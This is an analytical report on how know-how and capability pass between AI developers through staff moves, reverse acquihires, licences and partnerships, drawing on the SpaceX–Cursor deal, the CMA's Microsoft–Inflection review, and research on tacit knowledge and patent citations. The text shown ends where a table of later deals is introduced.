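# Detecting capability transfer between AI labs through hiring and partnerships without a change of control

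## What passes between AI developers, and what a change of control would reveal

Capability transfer between AI developers is a gain in what one developer can build or do that comes from another developer's people, technology or information. It can happen through a takeover, but also when engineers change employers, start-ups license technology to larger firms, investors with small stakes see confidential plans, or separately owned companies train models together. Anyone who tracks only which company owns which will miss these other transfers.

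Competition authorities care because a firm that hires away a rival's best people may weaken competition as much as one that buys the rival. According to National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*, three US senators have urged federal agencies to examine such deals, and Acting Assistant Attorney General Omeed Assefi has described them as a potential "red flag" when companies seem to have structured them to avoid merger review. Security officials worry that the means to build, say, a model that can break into computer networks may have reached another company or country. People who forecast or oversee dangerous capabilities need to know how many developers are close behind the leader, and a forecast that treats developers as independent will go wrong if staff and methods move between them.

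### What a developer's capability consists of

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It needs many chips, but it can rent them from a cloud provider without learning anything from a rival. The rest of its capability depends on things that pass between developers in very different ways.

| Item | Can someone copy it? | Can the owner license it? | Can a person carry it in memory? |
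|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's responses | Yes, with access to the files | Yes | No |
| Code: the programs that prepare data, spread training over thousands of chips and run the finished model | Yes | Yes | The design, though not the full text |
| Training data: the text, software and examples of work that a model learns from | Yes, though the files are very large | Yes, if the owner holds the rights | No, but a person can remember which sources helped |
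| Training recipe: the mix of data, the order of stages, the settings and the rewards | Yes, where someone wrote it down | Yes, often with help from staff | Much of it |
| Records of failed experiments | Yes, where they exist | Yes | The main lessons |
| Skill of people and teams | No | No, though a contract can buy their help | One person's skill, yes; a team's, only in part |

A model's weights are the most complete single thing a developer could hand over, since anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model immediately. They are less useful for building the next model, because they result from thousands of decisions about data, settings and the order of work, and nobody can recover all those decisions from the weights.

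A developer needs know-how to build its next model. This is the practical knowledge of how to build and run AI systems, including which approaches failed. Companies publish some of it, usually only in outline. In April 2026 Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool of the same name, wrote that it had scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) more than twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model, and had added continued pretraining (further training of an existing model on a large body of data) for Composer 2. A competitor can learn from this that the two steps are worth trying, but not which tasks Cursor used, how it scored the answers, or what it tried first and gave up.

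Knowing which methods have failed can save a team weeks of work. In an invented example, a team has ten candidate methods, only one of which works, and each trial takes two weeks. If the team tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 trials on average, or eleven weeks. A new colleague remembers from her last job that three of the methods fail, which cuts the average to four trials, or eight weeks. She has copied no files, and she may have described nothing that her old employer still uses. This transfer is hard to detect because its main trace is that the team skipped a few experiments.

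Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working with those who have it. An experienced engineer may be able to judge whether a sudden jump in a model's error will pass or ruin the training run, or which results from a small model will hold in one a hundred times larger, without being able to give a rule for either. A team also has tacit knowledge that no member has alone, such as whose hunches to trust and who notices which kind of mistake. Ten people who leave together for one firm therefore probably take more knowledge with them than ten who join different firms.

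Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. They found an internal document in which one of the cloud companies argued against waiting for its own models to mature, because a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models. The document is good evidence of what the company hoped to learn, but it does not show that the company learned it.

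### What a change of control sets off

A change of control occurs when a different party gains the power to direct a company, usually by acquiring most of the votes. Many legal checks apply at that point. A buyer with public shareholders has to tell them about a large purchase. Competition authorities and officials who screen investments for security risks may examine the deal before it closes, under rules that differ by country. The company's suppliers and customers may also have contracts that they can end when its owner changes.

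SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, and its AI arm is now called SpaceXAI. On June 16, SpaceX signed a merger agreement with Cursor. It then filed a Form 8-K, which US listed companies use to report major events. The filing, described in Open's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet*, made public the price, the parties and the plan to keep Cursor as a wholly owned subsidiary. Regulatory steps followed, and SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) covered them the day before the deal closed on August 14.

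Two weeks later, on August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, using a right to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and supplied it with models under a custom agreement. It proposed to shut off access on November 12, which it said was the latest date it could, and to give Cursor no new models in the meantime. November 12 is ninety days after the closing, which would fit a ninety-day window, though OpenAI did not disclose the window's length.

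OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Twitter claim is one side's account of a dispute. The admission is stronger evidence because Musk made it against his own interest. It also bears directly on capability transfer, because the violation was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A customer who uses OpenAI's models over the internet doesn't receive their weights but can use their answers as training data. OpenAI added that it felt a new level of accountability for how customers would use Astra, its upcoming model. It did not accuse Cursor of misuse.

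An obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI wanted to stop supplying a competitor, whatever it thought of that competitor's honesty. Fortune (2026) reported that the purchase was meant to give SpaceX a coding product to compete with OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI and Musk had spent much of the year in court.

The cutoff never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on December 2 announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement added Astra, the model OpenAI had singled out in August. SpaceX's ownership of Cursor had not changed since August, so ownership alone cannot have been the obstacle. OpenAI said the new terms put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, which fits the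 reason it gave in August. But the reversal fits equally well with OpenAI having used its right to cancel as a way to bargain, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

For detection, it matters more that the clause took effect only after the two companies had trained and released a model together. SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership on April 21, under which Cursor would train its models on xAI's Colossus computers. Under the terms reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. In June SpaceX said that the two had been jointly training a model "for the past few months". They released that model, Grok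 4.5, on July 8, five weeks before control changed, and both SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* credit it to joint work. Its successor, Grok 4.6, came out two days before the closing.

Cursor therefore had months in which it could have passed its know-how, or the outputs of other companies' models, to SpaceXAI before OpenAI's right to cancel began. There is no public evidence that it passed on any of OpenAI's outputs. If SpaceX had taken the other option and paid the $10 billion without buying Cursor, the engineers could have done the same joint work on the same model, and OpenAI could not have used the clause it relied on to cancel.

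### Routes that may set off nothing

In March, before the partnership, xAI hired two senior product engineers from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who were to report directly to Musk, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers*. Individual hires are the most common way for capability to move between developers. The new employer gains its recruits' knowledge and skills, and it usually needs no regulator's approval and files no public notice. Outsiders could confirm these two hires because both engineers posted about the move on X.

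A company can also carry out a reverse acquihire, hiring a start-up's core team and licensing its technology without buying the start-up, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up may go on using the technology and may license it to others. The licence covers the code and the weights, and the people bring the know-how to use them. The case closest to Cursor, described in the National Law Review, is Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf, another AI coding start-up. Google reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers, but took no stake. A Windsurf supplier with a change-of-control clause like OpenAI's would have had no grounds to invoke it over the Google deal.

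Minority stakes and partnerships leave staff where they are but let information pass between the companies. In the partnerships the FTC studied, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total and could gain access to their partners' models, development methods and confidential chip plans. FTC staff warned that a cloud company could use such information to build its own competing models, but they did not report that any had done so.

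### Three questions to keep apart

Much confusion about these deals comes from using the answer to one of three questions to answer another. The first is whether people or rights moved, which includes who changed employer, who may now use which technology, and who can see whose plans. The second is whether capability moved, meaning that the receiving company can now build or do something because of what it received. The third is how much capability moved, measured for instance in lead time, the number of months sooner the company reaches a capability than it otherwise would have.

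Names, dates, a partnership and a merger filing show that people and rights moved between SpaceX and Cursor. The best evidence that capability also moved is that both companies credit Grok 4.5 to joint training. Cursor therefore likely contributed something, although the two were about to merge and each had reason to promote the collaboration. It is harder to tell whether Cursor gained capability from SpaceX. Cursor had described itself as short of computing power, and Colossus removed that limit, so Cursor could have trained a better model without learning anything from SpaceX.

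There is almost no evidence of how much Cursor contributed to Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI published a chart in which the model scored 62% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 55.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* adds that the company trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Measuring Cursor's contribution would require an estimate of what SpaceXAI would have scored with the same chips but without Cursor, and neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor has published one.

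The purchase price doesn't measure how much capability was transferred, because it also covers other assets. Cursor had annualised revenue of about $2 billion, and the $60 billion paid for its customers and brand as well as its engineers' knowledge. Capability can also be transferred without a deal. xAI trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which required neither a hire nor a licence, so a search limited to staff moves and contracts would have missed it.

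## How know-how moves with individual staff

Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg left Cursor for xAI, but it is hard to say whether capability moved with them. For it to have done so, they had to know something useful that xAI's engineers did not, and they had to be free to use it. xAI also needed the computing power, code and colleagues to apply it before it went out of date. Any of these conditions can fail, and an outsider who sees only the staff list cannot tell whether they were all met.

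### From a new hire to a new capability

A recruit's knowledge depends on what she worked on, and the name of her old employer is only a rough guide to what she knows. Frontier developers split their work among many teams, so someone who designed rewards for coding tasks may know little about how her colleagues chose the pretraining data. Her new employer may also already know most of what she learned. The recruit in the earlier example, who remembered three failed methods, would have saved her new team nothing if it had already tried them.

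The law usually lets an engineer take her general skill and experience to a new job, but not her old employer's confidential information, even if she carries it only in her head. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that property rights are only a partial barrier to the spread of information through job moves, because it is so difficult to define one item of information sharply enough to tell it from similar ones. Memories of failed experiments can be hard to classify, because an engineer who tells her new team that a method isn't worth trying may be using her judgement or disclosing a confidential result, and she may not know which. Courts decide such questions when a company sues over trade secrets, but most hires never lead to a lawsuit.

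An engineer who changes firms also needs the hardware and tools to apply what she knows. If she knows how to keep a training run stable across 50,000 chips, she can do little with that knowledge at a firm that has 500. If she relied on tools her old colleagues spent years building, she will spend her first months rebuilding some of them. But a move can also make knowledge more valuable. With access to Colossus, Milich and Ginsberg may have been able to try things at xAI that they could only have discussed at Cursor.

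Finally, knowledge ages, and some of it ages quickly. The best settings for one model on one generation of chips may be useless for the next, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 only five weeks after Grok 4.5. A feel for which small experiments to trust probably lasts much longer. A simple formula shows why the difference matters. Suppose a piece of know-how would save a rival V weeks on the day the engineer resigns, and that this saving halves every h months. If she starts work d months later, the remaining saving is

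V × 2^(−d/h).

If V is eight weeks and h is six months, four weeks remain after a six-month wait and two remain after a year. If h is 24 months, almost six weeks remain after a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured h for AI know-how.

### Knowledge that did not travel on paper

Staff who move between developers may know things that a careful reader of the published papers would not. The classic evidence for this comes from physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth, and later interviewed at the North American laboratories from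 which the technique had come. The case suits the question because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. The laser was also inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Every laboratory that copied the laser had learned how from another laboratory, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Nobody Collins spoke to had done it from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then.

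Some of the gaps in published articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always included enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Scientists also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which was an effective way to withhold know-how because the visitors did not know what to ask.

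In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. A second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had been completely successful. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

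Harry Collins's best example, which he described in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, is a laser that would not work if the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode was too long. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was what they had seen. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The visitors could get this right without understanding why it mattered, so they could also have passed it on without knowing they had done so.

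Collins drew twelve links through which laboratories had obtained the information they used, and only four involved people moving for a long period. A perfect record of who worked where would have missed the other eight. Asking the scientists would not have reliably filled the gap, because people forget where they got their ideas. Some of what looks like copying may also be people working on the same problem at the same time. One British laboratory and one in France, for example, were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser.

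Unlike a laser, software can be copied exactly, so an engineer who obtains a model's code and weights does not have to reproduce physical details such as the length of a wire. The comparison with lasers holds better for a large training run, which involves hundreds of choices that depend on the company's own chips, data and tools. The company's engineers may not know which of those choices mattered. Collins studied only one device in a handful of laboratories, and he did not claim that it was impossible to build from written sources alone. His findings still make it plausible that a person brings knowledge that a rival cannot get by reading.

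### Counting ideas with patent citations

Economists have used patents to study how much know-how hiring generally adds, because patents record thousands of job moves and some of the knowledge that moves with them. A patent lists its inventors and the company that owns it, so a researcher can see when an inventor starts patenting for a different firm. It also cites earlier patents. If the new employer cites the recruit's old inventions more often after she arrives, it is probably making more use of her ideas.

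Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, used patents to study engineers who moved from American to foreign companies. They found that a move was most likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past technology, the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and she worked outside the firm's core business after she arrived. Moves within a country and moves across borders transferred knowledge about equally well.

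If the same holds for AI, a newcomer should learn more from hiring a frontier developer's staff than another frontier developer would. That seems likely, though the measure may exaggerate the difference. Close rivals already build on much of the same earlier work, so researchers would struggle to detect from patents that one had learned a small but valuable technique from the other.

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) estimated that a firm's use of a recruit's earlier inventions roughly triples after it hires her, rising by 219% on average. Their 2010 working paper, which describes the method in detail, put the increase at 202%.

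Singh and Agrawal began with 3,976 patents whose inventors, each named alone on the patent, later changed firms. They paired each one with a patent of the same year and technical class whose inventor stayed put, and counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent over twelve years. The comparison matters because firms tend to recruit people whose work they already use. Before the move, the hiring firm cited the future recruit's patent 0.0140 times a year on average and the matched patent 0.0051 times. Afterwards the rates were 0.0396 and 0.0061. The extra increase for the recruit's patent is therefore

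(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246 citations a year.

With fuller statistical controls, the estimated effect of hiring was 0.0283 additional citations per patent per year, or 202% of the starting rate. Comparing the two groups only after the move would have given 484%, because it would have counted the firm's existing interest as an effect of hiring. The absolute effect is small, at about one additional citation a year for every 35 patents.

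Who made the additional citations matters more for AI. Much of what looks like a firm learning from a recruit is the recruit continuing her own work at the new firm. In a smaller and more closely matched sample, the recruit accounted for 46% of the increase, people who had patented with her for 22%, and everyone else at the firm for only 32%. Eight years later she was still responsible for more than a third of the citations, although Singh and Agrawal had expected her share to shrink quickly as her colleagues learned from her.

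The researchers were cautious about crediting the hire for the rise in citations, because a firm might hire an inventor as it moves into her field for other reasons, and it would then cite her patents more even without her. The method also misses anyone who stops patenting after the move, such as an engineer who becomes a manager and teaches others.

Patent citations are close to useless for monitoring AI developers. The companies keep most training recipes secret, so those recipes produce no citations, and nobody patents failed experiments. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. Collins had already raised a deeper objection to citation measures, which is that they track only knowledge that people have managed to put into words. The patent studies are still useful as evidence of how a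 recruit's knowledge spreads, or fails to spread, inside a firm.

### What firms gain from hiring AI workers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied AI workers directly and used company sales instead of patents. From about 460 million US job records for 2010 to 2023, they identified about 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions contained AI terms. They traced which companies had supplied AI staff to 3,502 US public firms over the previous five years.

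For each hiring firm they calculated an "AI pool", the average AI intensity of the companies it hired from:

AI pool = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of company i's staff who do AI work, and pᵢ is the share of the firm's AI recruits who came from company i. If a firm took 60% of its AI recruits from a company where 2% of staff do AI work, and 40% from one where 0.5% do, its pool is 1.4%. Wang and colleagues tested whether firms with larger pools had higher sales than others in the same industry and year with similar capital, materials and staff.

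The estimate implies that doubling the pool is associated with only about 0.35% more sales. Wang and colleagues' headline claim is that the gains are two to three times larger than those from hiring ordinary IT workers. Before adjustment, the AI effect is smaller, at around 0.5% against 2% to 3% in earlier IT studies. It is larger only after each effect is divided by the group's share of the workforce, which is about 0.2% for AI workers and 2% for IT workers. On those round figures, the ratio is between 1.7 and 2.5. When Wang and colleagues controlled for the hiring of other IT staff, the AI coefficient fell from 0.005 to 0.002.

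Wang and colleagues found that firms gained when they hired from companies with flat hierarchies, or from "lean" companies that test ideas quickly with prototypes and controlled experiments. Once the analysis included either trait, the AI intensity of the source company no longer made a clear difference. When it included both traits, only flatness made a clear difference. The researchers suggest that such companies produce generalists who have seen a project through from data to customer and can do the same elsewhere. As evidence, they report that these recruits held broader roles and received larger pay rises when they moved.

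The measurements behind this appealing explanation are weak, though it would fit a small AI lab well. The terms used to classify a worker as "lean" include "validation", "verification" and "lab (technician)", which would apply to many people who have never worked anywhere like a start-up. Flatness is the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and the scheme recognises at most twelve levels, so very large companies score as flat almost automatically. The summary statistics show flatness ranging from 0 to 12, as one would expect from a count of levels. Unless Wang and colleagues rescaled the ratio, it's unclear what they measured.

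Even a cleaner version would provide little evidence about frontier AI. The data include only public companies as hiring firms, so they can show gains from recruits at Microsoft but not at OpenAI or Anthropic. AI workers include anyone whose job description mentions common tools for sorting customers or predicting sales. Sales can also rise because a retailer uses AI better, even if no one has built a better model. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also treats AI know-how as travelling with workers, but its main outcome is a company's market value, which is an even less direct measure of what the company's models can do.

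### Non-competes and paid notice

Employers can try to slow the transfer of know-how by delaying staff moves. A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after she leaves. A paid notice period has a similar effect between her resignation and the end of her employment. Her employer keeps paying her and can tell her to stay at home, which the British call garden leave. Both measures make her wait while her knowledge ages. The formula above suggests that six months could halve the value of the recent settings she knows but barely reduce the value of her judgement.

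California does not enforce non-competes against ordinary employees. The ban dates from 1872, and since January 2024 state law has also covered contracts signed outside California. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore generally leave one developer and join a competitor immediately, though she still owes her old employer confidentiality. UK courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Senior staff in the UK also often have notice periods of several months.

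The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The FTC adopted one in April 2024, a federal court in Texas struck it down that August before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rules still vary by state, and some favor employers more than California's do. Since 2025, Florida has let employers hold some highly paid staff to restrictions of up to four years. In the UK, a 2023 plan to cap non-competes at three months never became law. The government reopened the question in November 2025, with options ranging from a cap to an outright ban. Until Parliament acts, courts will continue to judge non-competes by whether they are reasonable.

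There is good evidence that non-competes reduce movement between employers, although the effect can be modest. Wang and colleagues cite Liyan Shi (2023), who found that executives with non-competes had an annual probability of leaving about 1.8% lower than others. They also cite Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), who studied Michigan, where non-competes became enforceable in 1985, apparently without legislators intending it. Inventors there became less likely to change employers than inventors in comparable states. In Silicon Valley, where employers could not rely on non-competes, annual staff turnover at electronics firms exceeded 35% during the 1970s, according to AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 history of the region, which Singh and Agrawal quote.

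The claim that less movement means less transfer of capability needs separate evidence. Wang and colleagues tried to test it by using differences in state enforcement as a source of variation in hiring unrelated to the hiring firm's quality. The estimated gains from AI recruits remained positive, but their size varied so much that Wang and colleagues relied only on the direction of the result. Recruits who left states with weak enforcement also often came from California, and people from California differ in other ways, including where they learned their skills. Wang and colleagues repeated their main analysis without firms based in California, but this does not exclude people whom firms in other states hired from California.

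Free movement of staff could speed up or slow down total progress. Singh and Agrawal point out that it spreads ideas, but that firms may invest less in research and training if they expect rivals to benefit.

In California, a recruit's knowledge can reach her new employer within days of her resignation, but in London she may first spend six months out of public view. In that case, an analyst who counts from her departure will look for effects too early.

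### Can one person carry a lead?

Companies sometimes act as though a single researcher could bring a rival's lead with them. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered individual researchers $200 million or more. These offers are evidence of what Meta hoped to gain, but they don't show whether the hiring worked.

One person can plausibly carry valuable knowledge to a new employer, because some of it is short enough to state in a sentence. The most valuable sentence may be that something works. The builders of the first TEA laser went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. Once other laboratories heard that it did, they knew the effort was worth making, even though they did not yet know how to build one. A researcher who tells a new employer which of three expensive approaches succeeded could likewise save it months, provided it already has the chips and engineers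 to follow her advice. Singh and Agrawal's results also suggest that individuals matter a great deal, since much of the new employer's use of a recruit's ideas depended on her for a long time.

That same finding counts against the stronger claim. If two-thirds of the benefit stays with the recruit and her collaborators, the rest of the firm has learned little, and building a frontier model requires the rest of the firm. Star performers can also do worse after they move. *Can They Take It with Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed leading Wall Street analysts who changed employers. Their performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years, especially if they moved to a weaker firm or moved alone. Those who joined a stronger firm had no significant drop. AI research needs far more equipment than stock analysis, so AI researchers probably depend on their surroundings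 at least as much as analysts do.

How much of a developer's lead a rival can close with a single hire depends on what the lead consists of. Suppose the developer is six months ahead: one month because of a method that a researcher could explain, two because of internal tools, and three because it has more chips. Hiring the researcher would save the rival about a month, and perhaps part of the next two if she can rebuild the tools. If the rival lacked only the method, the same hire could close the whole gap. Her old employer normally keeps the method, so its lead shrinks only because the rival catches up. It may also learn something in return, since people who change jobs often stay in touch with their former colleagues.

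On balance, the evidence suggests that most of a developer's lead comes from its teams and infrastructure. The important exception is when a well-equipped rival is missing only one idea, which a single researcher may be able to supply. A company that is missing more than that has reason to hire the researcher's colleagues as well.

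## Hiring a whole team and licensing its technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone who worked at Inflection AI, a two-year-old start-up with its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. It also licensed Inflection's technology, but it didn't buy the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, investigated anyway. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is probably the most detailed public account of a reverse acquihire, because the authority could require both companies to hand over internal documents. The published version omits the price, the number of people hired and most of what those documents contain. Outsiders have to rely on the press for the price, which Griffith and Metz, in *New AI deal*, put at more than $650 million.

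### What each part of the deal did

Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, became head of Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became the division's chief scientist. The people who moved had done a wide range of jobs at Inflection, so Microsoft gained the team's shared knowledge and habits as well as what each engineer knew.

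The non-exclusive licence let Microsoft use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. According to the CMA, it covered everything Inflection had that was relevant to developing models and chatbots. Without the licence, Inflection could have accused the recruits of using its confidential information. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that they could use their know-how without the risk of litigation. This is evidence that Microsoft expected them to bring knowledge that Inflection might have had a right to protect.

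In a separate agreement, Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to waive any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft made its job offers only after it had the waiver. Without a waiver, a company that recruits most of another's staff could expect a lawsuit from the employer or its investors.

Microsoft also increased a credit line it had already given Inflection and removed limits on how Inflection could spend it. These changes gave the remaining company money to continue but transferred no know-how to Microsoft. The money probably made it easier for Inflection's board to agree to the deal and for Microsoft to argue that Inflection was still an independent business.

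The last part was a transition services agreement, under which Microsoft assigned some of its new recruits to give Inflection engineering and technical support for a limited period. This sent know-how back to the start-up. The CMA pointed out that Inflection needed the agreement so that its former employees could help its new ones. Inflection still owned its code and models but could not easily run them without the people who had left, which shows how much of a developer's know-how is in its staff.

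### The test for a transferred business

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". An enterprise therefore doesn't have to be a company, and someone can acquire one without buying shares. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's activities or only "bare assets".

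The distinction comes from a 2015 Supreme Court case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. A firm that rents computers and hires engineers on the open market has bought the means to start its own activity. If it instead takes over people and equipment that already work together, it may have acquired an activity that was already under way. The law is meant to cover only the second case.

The CMA first looked for economic continuity, meaning that at least part of the old business carries on under the new owner of the assets. It found that Inflection had mainly been developing a personal AI for consumers before the deal. It then compared this with the team's work at Microsoft, using Microsoft's board papers, planning documents from both companies and a transcript of the meeting at which Suleyman told his staff about the deal. The team now worked on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. The CMA concluded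 that at least Inflection's work on consumer AI had continued at Microsoft.

It then asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by buying the same things separately, and whether the extra benefit came from their having been used together at Inflection. In symbols, if V is the value to Microsoft, the comparison is

V(team and licence together) > V(same people and rights, bought one by one).

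The CMA found that Microsoft gained more by hiring an existing team than it would have by hiring equally good people one at a time. The team had "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" and could start immediately. As a hypothetical example, if fifty equally good engineers hired individually needed six months to learn to work together, hiring a ready-made team would save Microsoft those six months. The CMA did not estimate the size of the benefit, since it needed only to decide whether there was one.

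The authority also thought that a team with relevant know-how may be enough by itself, even without a licence or other assets. It wrote in one paragraph that the core team's know-how "may be" sufficient, and a few paragraphs later that acquiring the team "would be". Its reason was that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, so rights to it keep little value unless people with the right expertise continue to develop it. Microsoft's licence, for example, covered Inflection's technology as it stood on one day in March 2024, but the team could go on to develop newer technology.

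According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously applied its rules to a deal of this kind, and the rules will not cover every transfer of employees. The CMA investigated five AI partnerships between 2023 and 2025, and found that it had the power to intervene only in the case of Microsoft and Inflection. David Wong similarly argues that human capital can itself be the asset a company acquires under US law, in a Yale Law Journal comment that National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* summarises.

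UK merger law covers the acquisition of an enterprise only if the target's UK turnover is high enough, which Inflection's was not, or the parties together supply at least 25% of some product or service. The CMA used British web visits to chatbots in February 2024 and found a combined share of 60% to 70%, nearly all of it from ChatGPT. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI, the lowest level of control in UK merger law. Copilot and Pi had at most 5% each, so without ChatGPT the parties would have fallen well short of 25% on this measure. A firm with no chatbot or AI model in Britain could have hired the same team, gained the same know-how and quite possibly escaped review, so a regulator's inaction is weak evidence about whether capability moved.

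### Microsoft's replies

Microsoft argued that it had only hired people who had each chosen to resign and accept an individual offer. No offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, there was no minimum number of hires, and some of Inflection's staff had stayed or gone elsewhere. The CMA replied that, whatever the legal form of the moves, the core of the team now worked at Microsoft. It thought Microsoft's willingness to hire whoever accepted was normal when AI staff were so scarce.

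The authority seems right on this point. Without a minimum number of hires, Microsoft accepted the risk of getting only part of the team, but it got nearly all of it. The resignations were also less independent than Microsoft suggested, because everyone received an offer under a plan that Microsoft and Inflection had agreed on in advance.

Microsoft also pointed out that Inflection still owned Pi and its models and could license them to anyone. This matters to competition law because a company that keeps its product may go on competing. It matters much less for capability transfer, because Microsoft could use the code it had received while Inflection continued to use it too.

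Microsoft's argument about continuity is harder to dismiss. Inflection had been developing a business that would use a consumer chatbot to help sell AI models to companies. Microsoft did not continue that business. It assigned the recruits to an existing Microsoft product instead. The CMA answered that only part of the activity had to continue, but nearly all the passages that would show how closely the team's work at Microsoft followed its old plans are redacted. The CMA also made its decision at the first stage of an investigation, when it only needs to believe that a merger "is or may be" taking place. The finding deserves weight because of the documents the CMA saw, but it did not have to meet a trial's standard of proof.

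### Why the deal was cleared

The CMA decided that it could review the deal, then cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 by British web visits, and its share had not grown in early 2024 while several rivals gained many more visitors. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection, and some competitors did not know its products well enough to judge them.

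Inflection believed that Pi stood out for its emotional intelligence, or how well it noticed and responded to users' moods. Competitors told the authority that other chatbots had similar qualities or that the feature had limited importance. Inflection's plan to supply models to companies was at an early stage, and the potential customers who gave evidence had seen nothing in its models that they couldn't get elsewhere.

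These findings concern the harm to competition, but a team can be very valuable to a new employer even if few people used its last product. Microsoft and another participant told the authority that Inflection's latest model performed about as well on common tests as many competitors' models and had cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones. If the team had found cheaper ways to train a model, Microsoft could use them regardless of how many people visited Pi.

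The decision is therefore strong evidence that people and rights moved, and fairly good evidence that Microsoft gained a working team it could not otherwise have assembled as quickly. The published text contains no evidence that Copilot or Microsoft's models improved, which the authority did not need to know and did not measure.

The evidence also came late. The CMA called for comments on April 24 and gave clearance on September 4, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It published the full decision on October 24, more than seven months after Microsoft announced the hires. Know-how that lost half its value every six months would have lost more than half by then.

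### Later deals

Other large companies soon used the same structure. The table below leaves out Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI because Meta also bought a large minority stake.

The figures differ greatly in quality. Griffith and Metz give the best account of the 2024 prices. Their price for Character.AI came from two unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. Inc.'s *Google Poaches Windsurf's Founder as Top AI Talent Chooses a Big Paycheck* reports that the terms of the Windsurf deal also came from an unnamed person. 이's *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 '인재 인수'*, in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes what happened to several of the companies afterwards.

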